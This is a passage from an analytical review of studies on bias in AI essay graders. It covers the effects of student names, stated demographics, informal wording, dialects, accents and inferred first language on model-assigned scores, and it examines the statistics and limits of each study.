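The gaps on single documents may also have nothing to do with ethnicity. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models can react to details as irrelevant as a favourite colour, so they may be reacting to the words "Chen" and "Sergey" themselves. With only one name per group, an effect of being Chinese can't be distinguished from an effect of the word "Chen". Testing several Chinese names and several Russian ones would help to separate the two. If two Chinese names differed from each other on the book extract as much as "Chen" differs from "Sergey", ethnicity would be a poor explanation for the gap.

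"Sergey" is not a neutral baseline either. It is a foreign name in Britain, and Popov's published contrasts imply that it raised scores, compared with the plain filename, by 0.12 points for Sol, 0.25 for Sonnet and 0.09 for Argon. "Chen" raised them by 0.12, 0.20 and 0.03. For Sol and Sonnet, having a person's name at all affected scores much more, on average, than which of the two names it was.

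The filename's effect also depended on how it reached the model. Popov accessed the models through a service that drops the names of uploaded files, so each filename went into the prompt as text. In a small check with Sonnet and the exam answer, adding "Claude" to the filename this way raised the average score from 3.56 to 4.25. When Popov ran Sonnet through Claude's own software, the score was about 5.6 with either filename. When the text was uploaded there as a file, the "Claude" filename lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. Testing a bare model may therefore reveal little about how a marking tool built on it would score work.

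Finally, Popov asked for a general impression of writing quality, with no rubric and no mention of a student. A rubric as specific as the one for the question about Rose might reduce the effect of a name, though each lost point would count for more.

### Persistent and document-specific bias

Popov ran a second experiment to test whether label effects vary as much across a larger collection. Three models each wrote one text for each of 30 briefs, on subjects from inflation to espresso, making 90 texts. The same three judges scored each text 12 times under each of eight filenames. The two new filenames were "from_Catherine" and a version number, "v2". This produced 25,920 scores.

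For each judge, Popov then split the variance in the label effects into two parts. The persistent part is a label's average effect across all the texts. The document-specific part is how far its effect on a particular text departs from that average. If a label lowers one essay's score by 0.3 points and another's by 0.1, the persistent effect is −0.2, with document-specific departures of −0.1 and +0.1.

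| Judge | Persistent share, four human texts | Persistent share, 90 generated texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57% (51 to 95) | 64% (59 to 70) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19% (10 to 88) | 18% (13 to 26) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62% (53 to 92) | 63% (58 to 69) |

The brackets show 95% intervals. The estimates from the four human texts were very uncertain, but the shares from the larger collection were nearly the same and much less uncertain.

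By these figures, the document-specific bias is typically about twice as large as the persistent one in Sonnet and about three-quarters as large in Sol and Argon. Popov's statement that it is at least as large therefore holds only for Sonnet. Even in Sol and Argon, the document-specific bias is large enough to make an audit based on a handful of essays unreliable.

These shares do not measure how much of a *name* effect is persistent, because they pool all eight filenames. All three judges scored work with AI labels 0.11 to 0.13 points lower on average than work with human names, and this preference probably accounts for much of the persistent part. Popov did not report the gap between "Chen" and "Sergey" for the second experiment.

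Over many pieces of a student's work, document-specific effects average out but persistent ones do not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a name lowers a grade by 0.05 points on average, and that its effect varies between essays with a standard deviation of 0.25. On a single exam essay, that standard deviation is five times the average penalty. When grades are averaged over 25 pieces of coursework, the standard deviation of the name's effect falls to 0.05, while the average penalty is still 0.05.

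### Described eighth-graders

Experiments with stated identities date back to ChatGPT's first year. In the best-known one, Melissa Warr, Nicole Oster and Roger Isaac had ChatGPT 3.5 score identical passages of student writing and varied the prompt's description of the student. Mishra (2023) summarises the study in *BAIS*, and it appeared in the *Journal of Research on Technology in Education* in 2024. According to Delikoura and colleagues, the prompts described hypothetical eighth-graders who were Black or White, lower-class or upper-class, and at a public or an elite private school.

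Mentioning race raised scores above those from a control prompt, but scores for "Black" and "White" students did not differ significantly. However, students with low incomes or at public schools got lower scores than affluent students at elite private schools. Warr, Mishra and Oster (2024), in *Racist or just biased?*, add that the phrase "inner-city school" also lowered scores. They suspect, but cannot prove, that OpenAI had trained the model to avoid bias when a prompt mentions race openly.

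Warr, Oster and Isaac call this implicit racial bias because income and school type correlate with race in the United States. But a model that marked down poor students of every race equally would produce the same result. A bias about class itself is quite plausible, since models in the choosing experiments treated a student's wealth much like expertise. Warr and colleagues ran into a similar problem in a later experiment on musical taste. Essays that mentioned rap and essays that mentioned classical music received different scores, but the gap disappeared when country music replaced classical.

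ChatGPT's scores also depended on the order of the prompts within a conversation. If a low-income student follows a wealthy one in the same conversation, the model can compare them and more easily infer the user's purpose. A teacher who pastes a whole class's essays into one chat creates the same problem. Popov avoided it by starting a new conversation for every score.

ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, and its racial pattern did not carry over to GPT-4 in a related test. In *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models*, Baldwin had models choose one of two students for an award based on a standardised test, with hints about each student's group. GPT-3.5 favoured the Black student about two-thirds of the time, while GPT-4 showed no detectable bias. GPT-3.5 had to pick one student even if it rated the two almost equally, so a tiny difference in its ratings could have produced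 this large imbalance in awards.

### Do descriptions make graders more lenient?

*Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, a conference paper from March 2026, measured how demographic details about the writer affect a model's grading. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored writing by 652 American adolescents on a 100-point scale, with and without a description of the writer and with and without a rubric. Compared with scores for the text alone, scores were 2.22 points higher with the description, 3.04 points lower with the rubric, and 0.50 points higher with both, though this last difference was not significant.

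The paper interprets the increase as a possible overcorrection, in which models inflate the scores of marginalised students to appear fair, but its results don't fit this well. White students gained 1.73 points and Hispanic students 1.75, while Black and Asian students' scores did not change significantly. Transgender and gender-diverse students gained 2.16 points, but general leniency towards any writer who is described would explain most of the pattern. Comparisons between the groups are weak because each group wrote different texts and the researchers had to invent the students' class and religion.

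The paper also presents rubrics as a stabilising influence, and the two models agreed most when they had a rubric and no description. But the description still affected scores when the models had a rubric. Scores were 3.04 points below the starting level with a rubric alone and 0.50 above it with both. Adding the description therefore raised scores by about 3.5 points, more than it did without a rubric.

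In all three grading experiments, some kind of identity information raised scores above those for unlabelled work: race in ChatGPT 3.5, a full description in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2, and a first name in the 2026 models. The reason is unknown. Scores may rise because the prompt refers to a person, or just because it is longer. Either way, an unlabelled essay is a poor control for a labelled one. If an essay labelled "a Black student" scores two points higher than the same essay with no label, the gap indicates favouritism only if the essay scores lower when labelled "a White student".

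### Why different cues give different answers

A model that reacts to "I am Black" may not react to a name common among Black Americans. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* compared six ways of conveying the same identities to seven models, all older than Popov's. Four of the ways used a name or an outright statement, in either the standing instructions or the user's message. The other two used earlier conversations, either written by real people or generated by a model. The tasks included medical, legal and salary advice, moral judgements and political writing, but not grading.

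The researchers looked for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and characteristic:

| Cue | Combinations with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Name in the standing instructions | 1 of 24 |
| Earlier conversation with a real person | 9 of 24 |
| Identity stated in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

The models seemed almost unbiased when names were the only cue to a user's identity, but showed bias nearly everywhere when the prompt stated that identity. On two of the tasks, results for Black and White users moved one way when the cue was an earlier conversation and the opposite way when the prompt stated their race.

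A name doesn't make a student's group certain, but that uncertainty alone would not make the differences almost vanish. The researchers chose names for which at least 90% of the people in North Carolina's voter records belonged to the group in question. Suppose a model gave one of two groups 10 points more whenever it was certain of the group. If it treated a name as 90% certain, the gap would shrink only to 8 points.

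The researchers' explanation is that models mostly fail to connect a name with the group. They base this only on the models' answers and did not examine what happens inside the models. They also suggest that a model treats an outright statement of the group as a request to use that information. This seems plausible in marking, since a teacher who writes "this student is from a low-income family" presumably has a reason for mentioning it, and the model may adjust the score in response.

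The position of the cue could also matter, because the user's message comes later in the prompt and may have more influence. The contrast between 1 and 20 combinations could therefore reflect the kind of cue, its position, or both. An earlier conversation also reveals the user's interests, opinions and style, any of which might contribute to a gap.

Similar differences between cues appear in education. In *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), names alone changed written feedback less, and less consistently, than stated identities did. But names can matter a great deal when the model has little other information. In *Name of Thrones*, models rated students' competence, leadership and earning potential from their names, without any student work. East Asian names, and in some contexts South Asian ones, ranked above White names. A Western first name raised the ratings of East and Southeast Asian students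 further, especially girls. Based on those results, one would expect a bonus for "Chen", but Popov did not find one on average, perhaps because the models had a text to judge.

### Names and human teachers

Human teachers also react to names. Quinn (2022) had teachers grade one of two versions of a second-grader's personal narrative. The writer's brother was called Dashawn in one, to suggest a Black family, and Connor in the other, to suggest a White one. About 30% of teachers rated the Dashawn version at or above grade level, compared with 35% for the Connor version, according to The Hechinger Report. Quinn recommends standardised grading rubrics and considers them more promising than current anti-bias training.

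If the gap reflects the names, about one teacher in twenty judged the story differently because of a brother's name. This is hard to compare directly with Popov's results because a judgment about grade level is much coarser than a score to one decimal place. The human gap also comes from a single story, and Popov suggests that human markers may have document-specific biases too. If so, another story might have produced a larger gap or none.

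Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali registered a trial, *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), to test how teachers mark with a model's help, which is what matters for most schools. They planned to have 3,000 teachers each mark one authentic handwritten script under a randomly chosen student name. A third would have no AI, a third an ordinary chatbot, and a third an assistant trained to give either fair or harsh guidance. The trial was due to run from January to July 2026. The registration dates from the day before the planned start, so it gives the plan but no results.

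Unlike tests of models alone, this design can measure whether a teacher's name bias shrinks or grows when a chatbot offers an opinion, but the trial may be too small to measure it well. With two names, each group of 1,000 teachers would have about 500 marking under each name. If the rates under the two names were 30% and 35%, the gap would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the difference between two groups' gaps would have a standard error of about 4. The trial could easily miss the chatbot's effect even if it removed a bias of that size completely. Using numerical marks should help somewhat, because they carry more information than a verdict on grade level.

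### What hiding names can and cannot fix

A name can't affect the mark if the model never receives it, so hiding names is unusually reliable. It removes both persistent and document-specific effects, and nobody has to know their size or direction first. Popov proposes scrambling all the identifying information attached to a document before the model assesses it.

The alternatives are less dependable. *Prestige over merit* (2025), which reviews similar experiments on scientific papers, reports that instructions to be fair tend to reduce bias only superficially. Popov also suggests averaging the scores of several models, and the published gaps allow a rough check. Averaged over the three models, the gap between "Chen" and "Sergey" ranges from −0.12 on the book extract to +0.16 on the exam answer, compared with −0.35 to +0.24 for Argon alone. On the exam answer, Sonnet and Argon favoured "Chen"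 by similar amounts, so averaging removes only about a third of their gap.

A school has to hide more than the name field for this to work. Names also appear in filenames, page headers and sometimes the essay itself, and a chatbot with a memory may have the student's earlier conversations. The school's name should be hidden too. *Prestige over merit* describes an experiment in which models gave more than 1,000 economics papers higher ratings when they appeared under top male authors or elite institutions than when they were anonymous. In another experiment it describes, with nine models, the institution had a stronger and more consistent effect than gender. ChatGPT 3.5 gave lower scores to students at public schools, which suggests a similar problem in marking.

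It is also important to hide every student's name. If one student leaves their name out of the filename and the others include theirs, that student could lose about a quarter of a point with Sonnet, judging by the four texts. Hiding all the names treats students alike but may make the grader slightly more severe overall, so a school that set its pass mark using named essays would need to check it again.

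Hiding names does not remove signs of identity in the work itself. GPT-4o can partly infer a student's demographics from an essay, according to *Does the Prompt-Based Large Language Model Recognize Students’ Demographics and Introduce Bias*, and a mathematics answer can hint at social class by mentioning a shop, the kind of cue that *Dollar General or Whole Foods?* examines. Hiding names also does not correct a grader that rewards long essays or pulls marks towards the middle of the scale. If a teacher sees the name when reviewing the model's mark, the name can still affect the final grade.

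Schools that hide names from the grader still need to keep them on record so they can link marks to students. The record also lets schools check afterwards whether some groups lose more marks than others when a person grades the same essays.

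## The same answer in different wording, accents or settings

Hiding a student's name doesn't hide their wording, which can affect a model more than the name does. *It's How You Ask* (Field, 2026) found that four models wrote shorter, less sophisticated and less formal documents when the request contained hedges, tag questions and other features more common in women's writing. The name in the sign-off had no such effect. The models were drafting workplace documents, and a user who writes casually may want a casual reply. But when grading, a correct solution deserves the same credit in slang as in textbook prose, unless the prose is also being assessed.

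### Rewritten essays, equations and code

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026) used 20 mathematics questions, 20 Python programming tasks and 20 argumentative essay questions on social topics. The researchers wrote a correct answer to each in standard academic English, then rewrote it three times, once with grammar and spelling errors, once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers ("2x is becoming 8"), and once in informal language ("u gotta subtract 5 from both sides").

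Two open-weight models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored the 60 originals and 180 rewritten answers from 1 to 10. The prompt included a rubric and told the models not to penalise grammar, spelling, punctuation, writing style, informal language or non-standard English. They did so anyway on the essays:

| Rewritten version | Average points lost, Llama | Average points lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
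| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

All six losses were statistically significant. Jadhav and colleagues compare the largest to the difference between a B+ and a C+.

Results in mathematics and programming were very different from those in essays. The published averages imply that the typical penalty in those two subjects was under 0.07 points for Llama and about 0.13 for Qwen. Among the twelve combinations of model, subject and rewriting, the only significant penalty was the 0.40 points Qwen took off mathematics answers with non-native phrasing. This fits poorly with the researchers' suggestion that Qwen's more multilingual training may make it more tolerant of such phrasing. Qwen did penalise non-native phrasing less than Llama did in essays, but it also penalised the other rewritings less.

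### What the mathematics result leaves open

Both models gave nearly perfect scores to most of the mathematics answers, whatever the wording. The researchers' marks for the questions ranged from 7 to 10 across the whole dataset, and had almost no correlation with the models' scores in mathematics. In programming, the correlation was about 0.48.

Despite this ceiling, the experiment is reasonable evidence that these two models rarely mark down a fully correct solution for its style. The informal versions could still have lost points, as the essays did. But every original answer was correct, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model has to decide on partial credit.

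Suppose two students solving 2(x + 3) = 14 both forget to multiply the 3 by 2. One writes "2x + 3 = 14 so x gotta be 5.5" and the other writes "2x + 3 = 14. Therefore, x = 5.5." A grader might think the first student doesn't know the rule and the second made a slip. To test this, researchers would need to reword wrong and partly correct solutions as well as correct ones.

Averages can also hide a rare but serious error. Llama's average penalty for informal mathematics was 0.35 points, which was not significant. But the published effect size implies that the penalty varied between answers with a standard deviation of about 1.35. Those figures would result if one answer lost six points, another lost one and the other 18 lost none. Other combinations are possible, but some scores must have changed by two points or more.

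Jadhav and colleagues recommend restricting automated grading to objective subjects, where they consider the bias minimal. Their results support this for style bias on correct answers, but don't establish that models grade mathematics well in general. Sapkota and Murshed found large grading errors on a discrete mathematics exam, which suggests otherwise.

### Is the informal essay equally good?

Rewriting an equation informally can preserve every step, but an essay is harder to reword without changing its substance, because much of an argument's quality lies in how precisely the writer states it. In an invented example, "Some studies link heavy social media use to anxiety in teenagers" might become "social media is seriously messing kids up". The informal version makes a stronger claim and no longer mentions any evidence, so a marker who ignored style could still give it less credit.

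Jadhav and colleagues assigned one human mark to each question, not to each version of the answer, so they assumed that the rewritten versions were as good as the originals. Independent markers could have checked this by scoring both versions for content alone, although they too might have had trouble ignoring the style.

The penalties were very uniform, which is some indirect evidence that the rewriting did not damage some arguments more than others. For the informal essays Llama graded, Cohen's d was 4.25, so the average loss of 1.90 points was more than four times its standard deviation across essays. Since the scores are whole numbers, this is possible only if at least 16 of the 20 essays lost exactly two points. Similarly, Qwen must have taken exactly one point off 18 of the 20 essays with non-native phrasing.

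This looks more like a standard deduction for style than a reaction to what each essay had lost. It could also happen if a model gives almost all good essays a 9 and almost all slightly weaker ones a 7, because small losses of quality would then lower the score by two points whatever their size.

The essays with grammar and spelling errors best isolate the effect of style, because a misspelled word or a missing article rarely changes an argument. They lost 0.60 points with Llama and 0.30 with Qwen, and most of that loss seems due to style. The larger penalties for informal language probably include some style bias too, but how much is uncertain.

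A deduction of one or two points from nearly every essay does not average out over a year's coursework, unlike the name effects Popov found, which varied from document to document.

### Telling the grader to ignore style

Jadhav and colleagues conclude that instructions in the prompt failed to prevent the bias, and that it must lie too deep in the models for prompting to override. The first conclusion is right, but the experiment can't establish the second, because every prompt contained the instructions and there is no way to know what difference they made. Without them, the informal essays might have lost four points instead of two, or they might still have lost two. Scoring the same 240 answers again without the instructions would be an easy way to find out.

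The experiment doesn't test the second conclusion either. A prompt that introduces the subject as essay writing and then tells the model to disregard writing style is somewhat contradictory. Habibullah and colleagues found that a contradiction between an instruction and the rubric could make models stop grading sensibly. A clearer prompt might have worked better, such as one that listed the claims and evidence an essay needed for each mark.

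So a school shouldn't rely on telling the model to be fair to informal writers. It can test whether the instruction works by submitting formal and informal versions of a few essays, with and without the instruction.

### When writing quality should count

Whether a penalty for style is unfair depends on what the assignment is meant to measure, which assessment researchers call its construct. In Hardy's astronaut story, the model had to rate spelling and punctuation, so taking a mark off for misspellings was appropriate. On the reading question about Rose, a pupil who wrote "she is detirmined" would have named a character trait, so the misspelling should not lower the mark.

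Many essays fall between these cases because the rubric gives some marks for language and the rest for content. A grader can then count the same errors twice. Suppose an essay's score is 80% argument and 20% language, each marked out of 10. If the grader takes two points off language for clumsy grammar, the overall score should fall by 0.4. If the grader also takes one point off the argument because of the grammar, the overall score falls by 1.2, three times as much as it should. Sunkavalli measured this halo effect, which would disadvantage students who write in a second language even under a rubric that rightly includes grammar.

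Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a scoring system designed to ignore writing quality. It scores a test that asks students how they would handle a difficult situation, such as two friends disagreeing over how to run a group project. Answers are graded on skills like collaboration, not on spelling or grammar. Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, which administers the test.

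Researchers altered 545 real answers and had the system score them again on its scale of 1 to 5. The unaltered answers had averaged 3.11.

| Alteration | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10% of characters changed at random | 3.21 |
| 30% of characters changed at random | 2.98 |
| 40% of characters changed at random | 2.24 |
| Rewritten at about a third-grade reading level | 2.89 |
| Rewritten at about a thirteenth-grade reading level | 3.22 |
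| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Description of the scenario added | 3.12 |
| Stock phrase about being respectful added | 3.28 |

Spelling errors had surprisingly little effect on scores. Changing 30% of characters lowered the average score by only 0.13, even though it turned "results indicate" into "esflts indicape" in the paper's example. Random character changes are also harsher than most real misspellings, which tend to follow the sound of a word.

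Reading level had little effect on scores, though more than Walsh and Ivan's summary suggests. They stress that scores barely differed between answers up to six grade levels apart, but over the full range of ten grade levels the average rose by 0.33 points, or about 8% of the scale. Llama's penalty for informal essays was larger, at about 21% of its scale. Part of the 0.33-point rise could reflect content lost in simplification, since the simplest versions averaged 42 words and the originals 54.

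When Walsh and Ivan paired answers with questions about a different skill, the average score fell to 1.69, so the system was not giving every answer a similar score.

Two things might explain why the system did so much better than the graders in the essay experiment. It uses GPT-5-series models, which are newer and more capable. Its models also check each answer for specific features, such as a proposal for resolving a conflict, instead of giving an overall score. A simple statistical formula trained on human ratings then turns those features into a score. When a model only has to decide whether a proposal is present, slang has less opportunity to affect its judgment.

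This approach looks more promising than a general instruction to ignore style, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show that it explains their different results. Walsh and Ivan tested one system on one assessment, and did not test slang, dialect or non-native phrasing, which caused the largest penalties on essays. Running Jadhav and colleagues' 80 essays (the originals and the three rewritten versions) through a feature-based system would give a better comparison.

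### Errors, informality and dialect

The informal answers in the essay experiment used "u" for "you" and "boom" before the solution. Students of all backgrounds write like that in text messages, so penalizing it does not necessarily penalize a particular group. Dialects are more closely tied to identity and have consistent rules of their own, which a grader may treat as mistakes.

Agbeleoba's *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting* tested GPT-4 on four news texts, each written in Standard English and in Nigerian English, the variety that Nigeria's national news media use. GPT-4 gave the Nigerian versions significantly lower scores for professionalism. It described some of their features as errors or informalities and replaced those features when it rewrote the texts. Four texts are very few, and professionalism is not an academic mark. But the example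 shows that a rubric covering language also has to specify which variety of English counts as correct, or the model will apply its own standard.

Even a clear penalty for African American English would be hard to interpret, because it differs from Standard American English in both the race it suggests and its social prestige. Earlier research mostly compared these two dialects. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji added two Nigerian varieties to separate the effects of race and prestige, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). Standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin both suggest a Nigerian writer, but the first has more prestige. A model that mainly penalizes low prestige should mark down Pidgin more, while one that penalizes the writer's origin should mark down both.

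They had ten open-weight models judge 260 sets of sentences as if the writers were prospective tenants, neighbours or roommates. Each set expressed the same meaning in all four varieties. The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. Orji argues that since the four versions mean the same thing, only the dialect can explain a difference in the response. That assumption is reasonable for a single sentence. A grading experiment could use the same design, but it would need longer texts, and the assumption is riskier for a whole essay.

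### Shops, cars and music

A student's background can also show in what the answer mentions. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, presented at the American Educational Research Association's 2026 meeting, tested this with two versions of the same mathematics work. In one, the student's mother buys organic quinoa at Whole Foods, an expensive supermarket, and the work also mentions a Tesla and violin recitals. In the other, she buys rice at Dollar General, a discount chain, and the work mentions a pickup truck and quinceañeras (Latin American celebrations of a girl's fifteenth birthday). Both versions had four of six answers correct and deserved 67%. Eight models, all released by early 2025, graded each version 30 times.

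| Model | Lower-income version minus higher-income version, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −10.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −2.13 |
| GPT-4o mini | +1.00 (not significant) |
| Claude Haiku 3, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 |

Five of the eight models showed no gap because they gave both versions a perfect score every time, missing the two wrong answers in all 300 of their gradings. Their equal scores are therefore not evidence of fairness. Only the other three models' scores can be used to assess bias, and two of those models favoured the wealthier student.

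The published average gap for all eight models is +1.41, which would mean that the lower-income version scored higher. This must be a sign error, because the individual gaps average −1.41 and the accompanying text describes a bias in favour of the higher-income version. The published effect size for Gemini 2.0 Flash (d = −3.45) also looks wrong, because the test statistic, with 30 gradings per version, implies about −2.4. That is still very large, partly because Gemini's scores varied so little. The test's other figures imply that one version received practically the same score all 30 times.

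Each of the six questions is worth about 17 points, so a single question could account for the entire ten-point gap. In the published example, the change from $50 is "$23.03" in the Whole Foods version but "$23.0" in the Dollar General version. This may just be a typing error in the summary. But if the models saw "$23.0", a careful grader could legitimately have marked it wrong, and doing so in about 60% of gradings would produce a ten-point gap.

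The details also differ in more than the income they suggest. Quinceañeras suggest that the family is Latino, and a pickup truck might suggest a rural home. Thirty gradings show that Gemini reacted consistently to these two texts, but Popov's results suggest that a different set of problems could produce a much smaller gap or a gap in the other direction. Changing one detail at a time across many worksheets would address both limitations.

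It would also help to know the actual scores. If Gemini gave the wealthier student 95% and the poorer one 85%, for example, the poorer student's score was closer to the correct 67%. The unfairness would then come from overlooking the wealthier student's mistakes, and stricter grading might remove it.

In an earlier experiment, in May 2024, Mishra, Warr and Oster had five models score two versions of a seventh-grader's paragraph about preparing to study. The versions differed by one word, which made the student's music either "rap" or "classical". Each model graded each version 50 times. The classical version had the higher average in all five, by between 0.1 and 2.2 points out of 100, but only GPT-4 Turbo's gap of 1.7 points was significant. If music made no difference, the same version would still score higher in all five models about one time in sixteen. Claude 3 Opus scored the versions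 almost equally but wrote its feedback to the rap listener at a reading level nearly one grade lower.

Mishra and colleagues called the models racist on this evidence. That interpretation is doubtful because the gap later disappeared when country music replaced classical, which suggests that the models were rewarding classical music more than penalising rap. The prompt also asked for "highly personalized feedback", which encourages a model to pay attention to personal details but doesn't justify using them in the score.

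### From an accent to a score

An LLM grader may process a recording of a spoken answer directly, or it may receive only a transcript made by software. An accent can affect the score in both cases, but for different reasons.

Transcription software can mishear a spoken answer. If it records "the sum of the angles" as "some of the angels", even a fair grader will be marking nonsense. According to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), the leading transcription programs mishear Black people much more often than White people. A matched-pair test that starts from transcripts would miss this because the errors occur before grading. A school can check for them by having people correct a sample of transcripts and seeing whether the scores change.

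An accurate transcript removes a speaker's accent but keeps their way of talking. In *Invisible Filters* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash rated transcripts of job interviews with 100 British and 100 Indian applicants, with names and other identifying details removed. The Indian applicants' transcripts received lower scores on every quality, including hireability. But the applicants gave different answers, so the gap could reflect what they said, how they phrased it or the models' bias.

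If the model grades from audio, researchers can test for accent bias by having it score the same script read in several accents. It is hard to keep everything else the same, because speakers also differ in pace, pitch and confidence. One actor can perform several accents, but may do some better than others. Synthetic voices offer more control and are cheap enough to produce hundreds of matched answers. However, a voice generator may also imitate some accents worse than others, with odd pauses or distorted sounds that might affect the score.

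Asking people whether synthetic voices sound natural only partly shows whether the recordings are faulty. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) found that listeners rated Japanese-accented English lower than American English. Native English speakers were also more likely than Japanese listeners to mark down strong accents, even when the instructions asked them to judge how human the speech sounded. A low rating may mean that the voice is faulty or only that the listener isn't used to the accent. The researchers recommend using listeners who know the accent well. A grading experiment could also have the model score the script as plain text. If a gap between accents appears only when the model grades the recordings, the wording can't be the cause.

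Video also shows the model the speaker's face. In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues paired identical recordings of native speakers with different faces and had multimodal models evaluate the speech. Reusing the same audio avoids the problem of matching voices. The influence of the faces differed between English and Korean settings, so a test in one language may not predict the result in another. If appearance is irrelevant to a spoken exam, a school can withhold the video, much as it can hide names.

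A grader can't ignore the speaker's voice in a language test, where it may have to judge pronunciation and fluency. An accent that listeners understand easily need not lower the score, but the grader has to distinguish it from speech that is hard to follow. Testing whether it does this equally well for everyone requires many speakers. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) evaluated automated scoring of 90-second English role-plays by speakers from ten Asian language groups. The correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 depending on the speakers' first language.

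That range could be due to chance, because each group had only 4 to 20 speakers. If the true correlation were 0.7 for every group, a group of 20 could easily show anything from about 0.4 to 0.9, and smaller groups would vary more. The researchers therefore don't guarantee fairness for any one language. They also warn that speech recognition worked worst on the least proficient and most strongly accented speakers, which could distort the measurements of their fluency before scoring began.

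## Real student essays, first language and race

Deliberately rewording an answer isolates one feature of style, but real students' essays differ in many ways at once. To test whether a grader treats groups of real students differently, researchers need essays with human scores and information about the writers. The best-known collection, PERSUADE, contains over 25,000 argumentative essays by US students in grades 6 to 12 and is also used in research on written feedback. Trained raters scored each essay from 1 to 6. The records include each student's gender, race, economic status and disability status, and whether the student was still learning English. Eight of the 15 topics asked students to use their own reasoning and seven asked them to argue from supplied texts, according to *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026).

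### Guessing who wrote an essay

In *Does the Prompt-Based Large Language Model Recognize Students’ Demographics and Introduce Bias*, researchers at Monash University tested GPT-4o on 5,592 PERSUADE essays about six topics. In separate sessions, the model guessed the writer's gender, guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker, and scored the essay using a rubric and three graded examples. It could answer "uncertain" to either of the first two questions. The researchers ran each task five times with reworded prompts, then took the majority guess and the average score.

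| Average over six topics | Gender | First language |
|---|---|---|
| Essays for which GPT-4o ventured a guess | 8% | 99% |
| Correct guesses among those | 92% | 82% |

The 8% is about 450 essays. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o needed very distinctive language to guess a gender, but some students may simply have mentioned being a girl or a boy.

GPT-4o's guesses about first language were right for 82% of the essays, but always answering "native" would have been right for 90%, and would have beaten GPT-4o on five of the six topics. On summer projects, only 26 of 875 writers were non-native, and GPT-4o made about 115 wrong guesses. It must therefore have labelled at least 89 native speakers as non-native, far more than the 26 non-native writers it could have identified correctly. It did better on distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native and 86% of its guesses were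 right.

Some of these apparent mistakes may be correct. PERSUADE records whether a student is an English learner, and the researchers treat everyone else as a native speaker. A fluent student who grew up speaking Spanish would probably count as native, so GPT-4o would be marked wrong if it inferred that English was not the student's first language.

### Measuring a gap between groups

To compare the scoring of different groups, the Monash researchers used four measures from earlier work on educational scoring, including that of Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*. Let $S$ be the model's score for an essay and $H$ the human score. Three of the measures use $R^2$, the share of the variation in one quantity that a statistical model can explain:

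- Overall score accuracy (OSA) is the share of the variation in the squared error, $(S-H)^2$, that group membership explains.
- Overall score difference (OSD) is the same share for the plain error, $S-H$.
- Conditional score difference (CSD) is the extra share of $S-H$ that group membership explains once the human score is already in the model:

$$\text{CSD} = R^2(S-H \text{ from } H \text{ and group}) - R^2(S-H \text{ from } H \text{ alone})$$

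- Mean absolute error difference (MAED) is one group's average error, ignoring plus and minus signs, minus the other's.

In an invented example, a model's errors are −1, 0, 0 and 1 for four native speakers and 0, 1, 1 and 2 for four non-native speakers. On average, the model scores the native speakers correctly and the non-native speakers one point too high. OSD is 0.33, OSA is 0.17 and MAED is −0.5. If every error had the opposite sign, the model would score the non-native speakers one point too low on average, but all three figures would be the same. CSD has the same limitation, so any of the four measures can reveal a gap between the groups but not which group gained.

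### What happened to the scores

GPT-4o agreed moderately well with the human raters. Its QWK was 0.629 overall and between 0.456 and 0.606 on individual topics. The overall figure is higher than the figure for any single topic, probably because essays on different topics vary more in quality than essays on the same topic.

Gender made almost no difference. Most of the gender measures were not significant, and the significant ones explained less than 1% of the variation. Errors were about 0.06 points larger for girls, whether or not GPT-4o had guessed their gender.

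First language mattered more. Among writers whose background GPT-4o had guessed correctly, language explained 5.5% of the variation in the error, and the average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers. Among the rest, the overall differences were small and not significant. The researchers also fitted a regression, which gives the average error for each combination of true background and guess. These are the results for all topics together, leaving aside the 1% of essays marked "uncertain":

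| Writer | GPT-4o guessed "native" | GPT-4o guessed "non-native" |
|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Non-native speaker | 0.37 | 0.71 |

The paper's main finding is that GPT-4o's error for non-native writers grows when it recognises them as non-native, from 0.37 to 0.71. The added error is probably in these writers' favour.

The errors must be signed, because some of the published averages are negative, which is impossible for absolute or squared errors. For girls whose gender GPT-4o had not recognised, the average error on essays about community service was −0.17. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on PERSUADE by much the same team, defined the error as $S-H$, and the later paper refers back to it for its measures. On that definition, a positive error means that the model marked higher than the humans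 did. GPT-4o would then have scored recognised non-native writers an average of 0.71 points above the human raters, and recognised native speakers 0.29 points above.

This reading is likely but not certain. The later paper doesn't restate the sign convention for its regression, and other researchers subtract the scores in the opposite order. A comparison by the testing organisation ETS also found GPT-4o almost a point *harsher* than humans on PERSUADE essays. However, ETS showed the model no graded examples, while the Monash prompt included three. Sunkavalli's audit showed how much a prompt can change a grader's severity.

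### Why recognition may not be the cause

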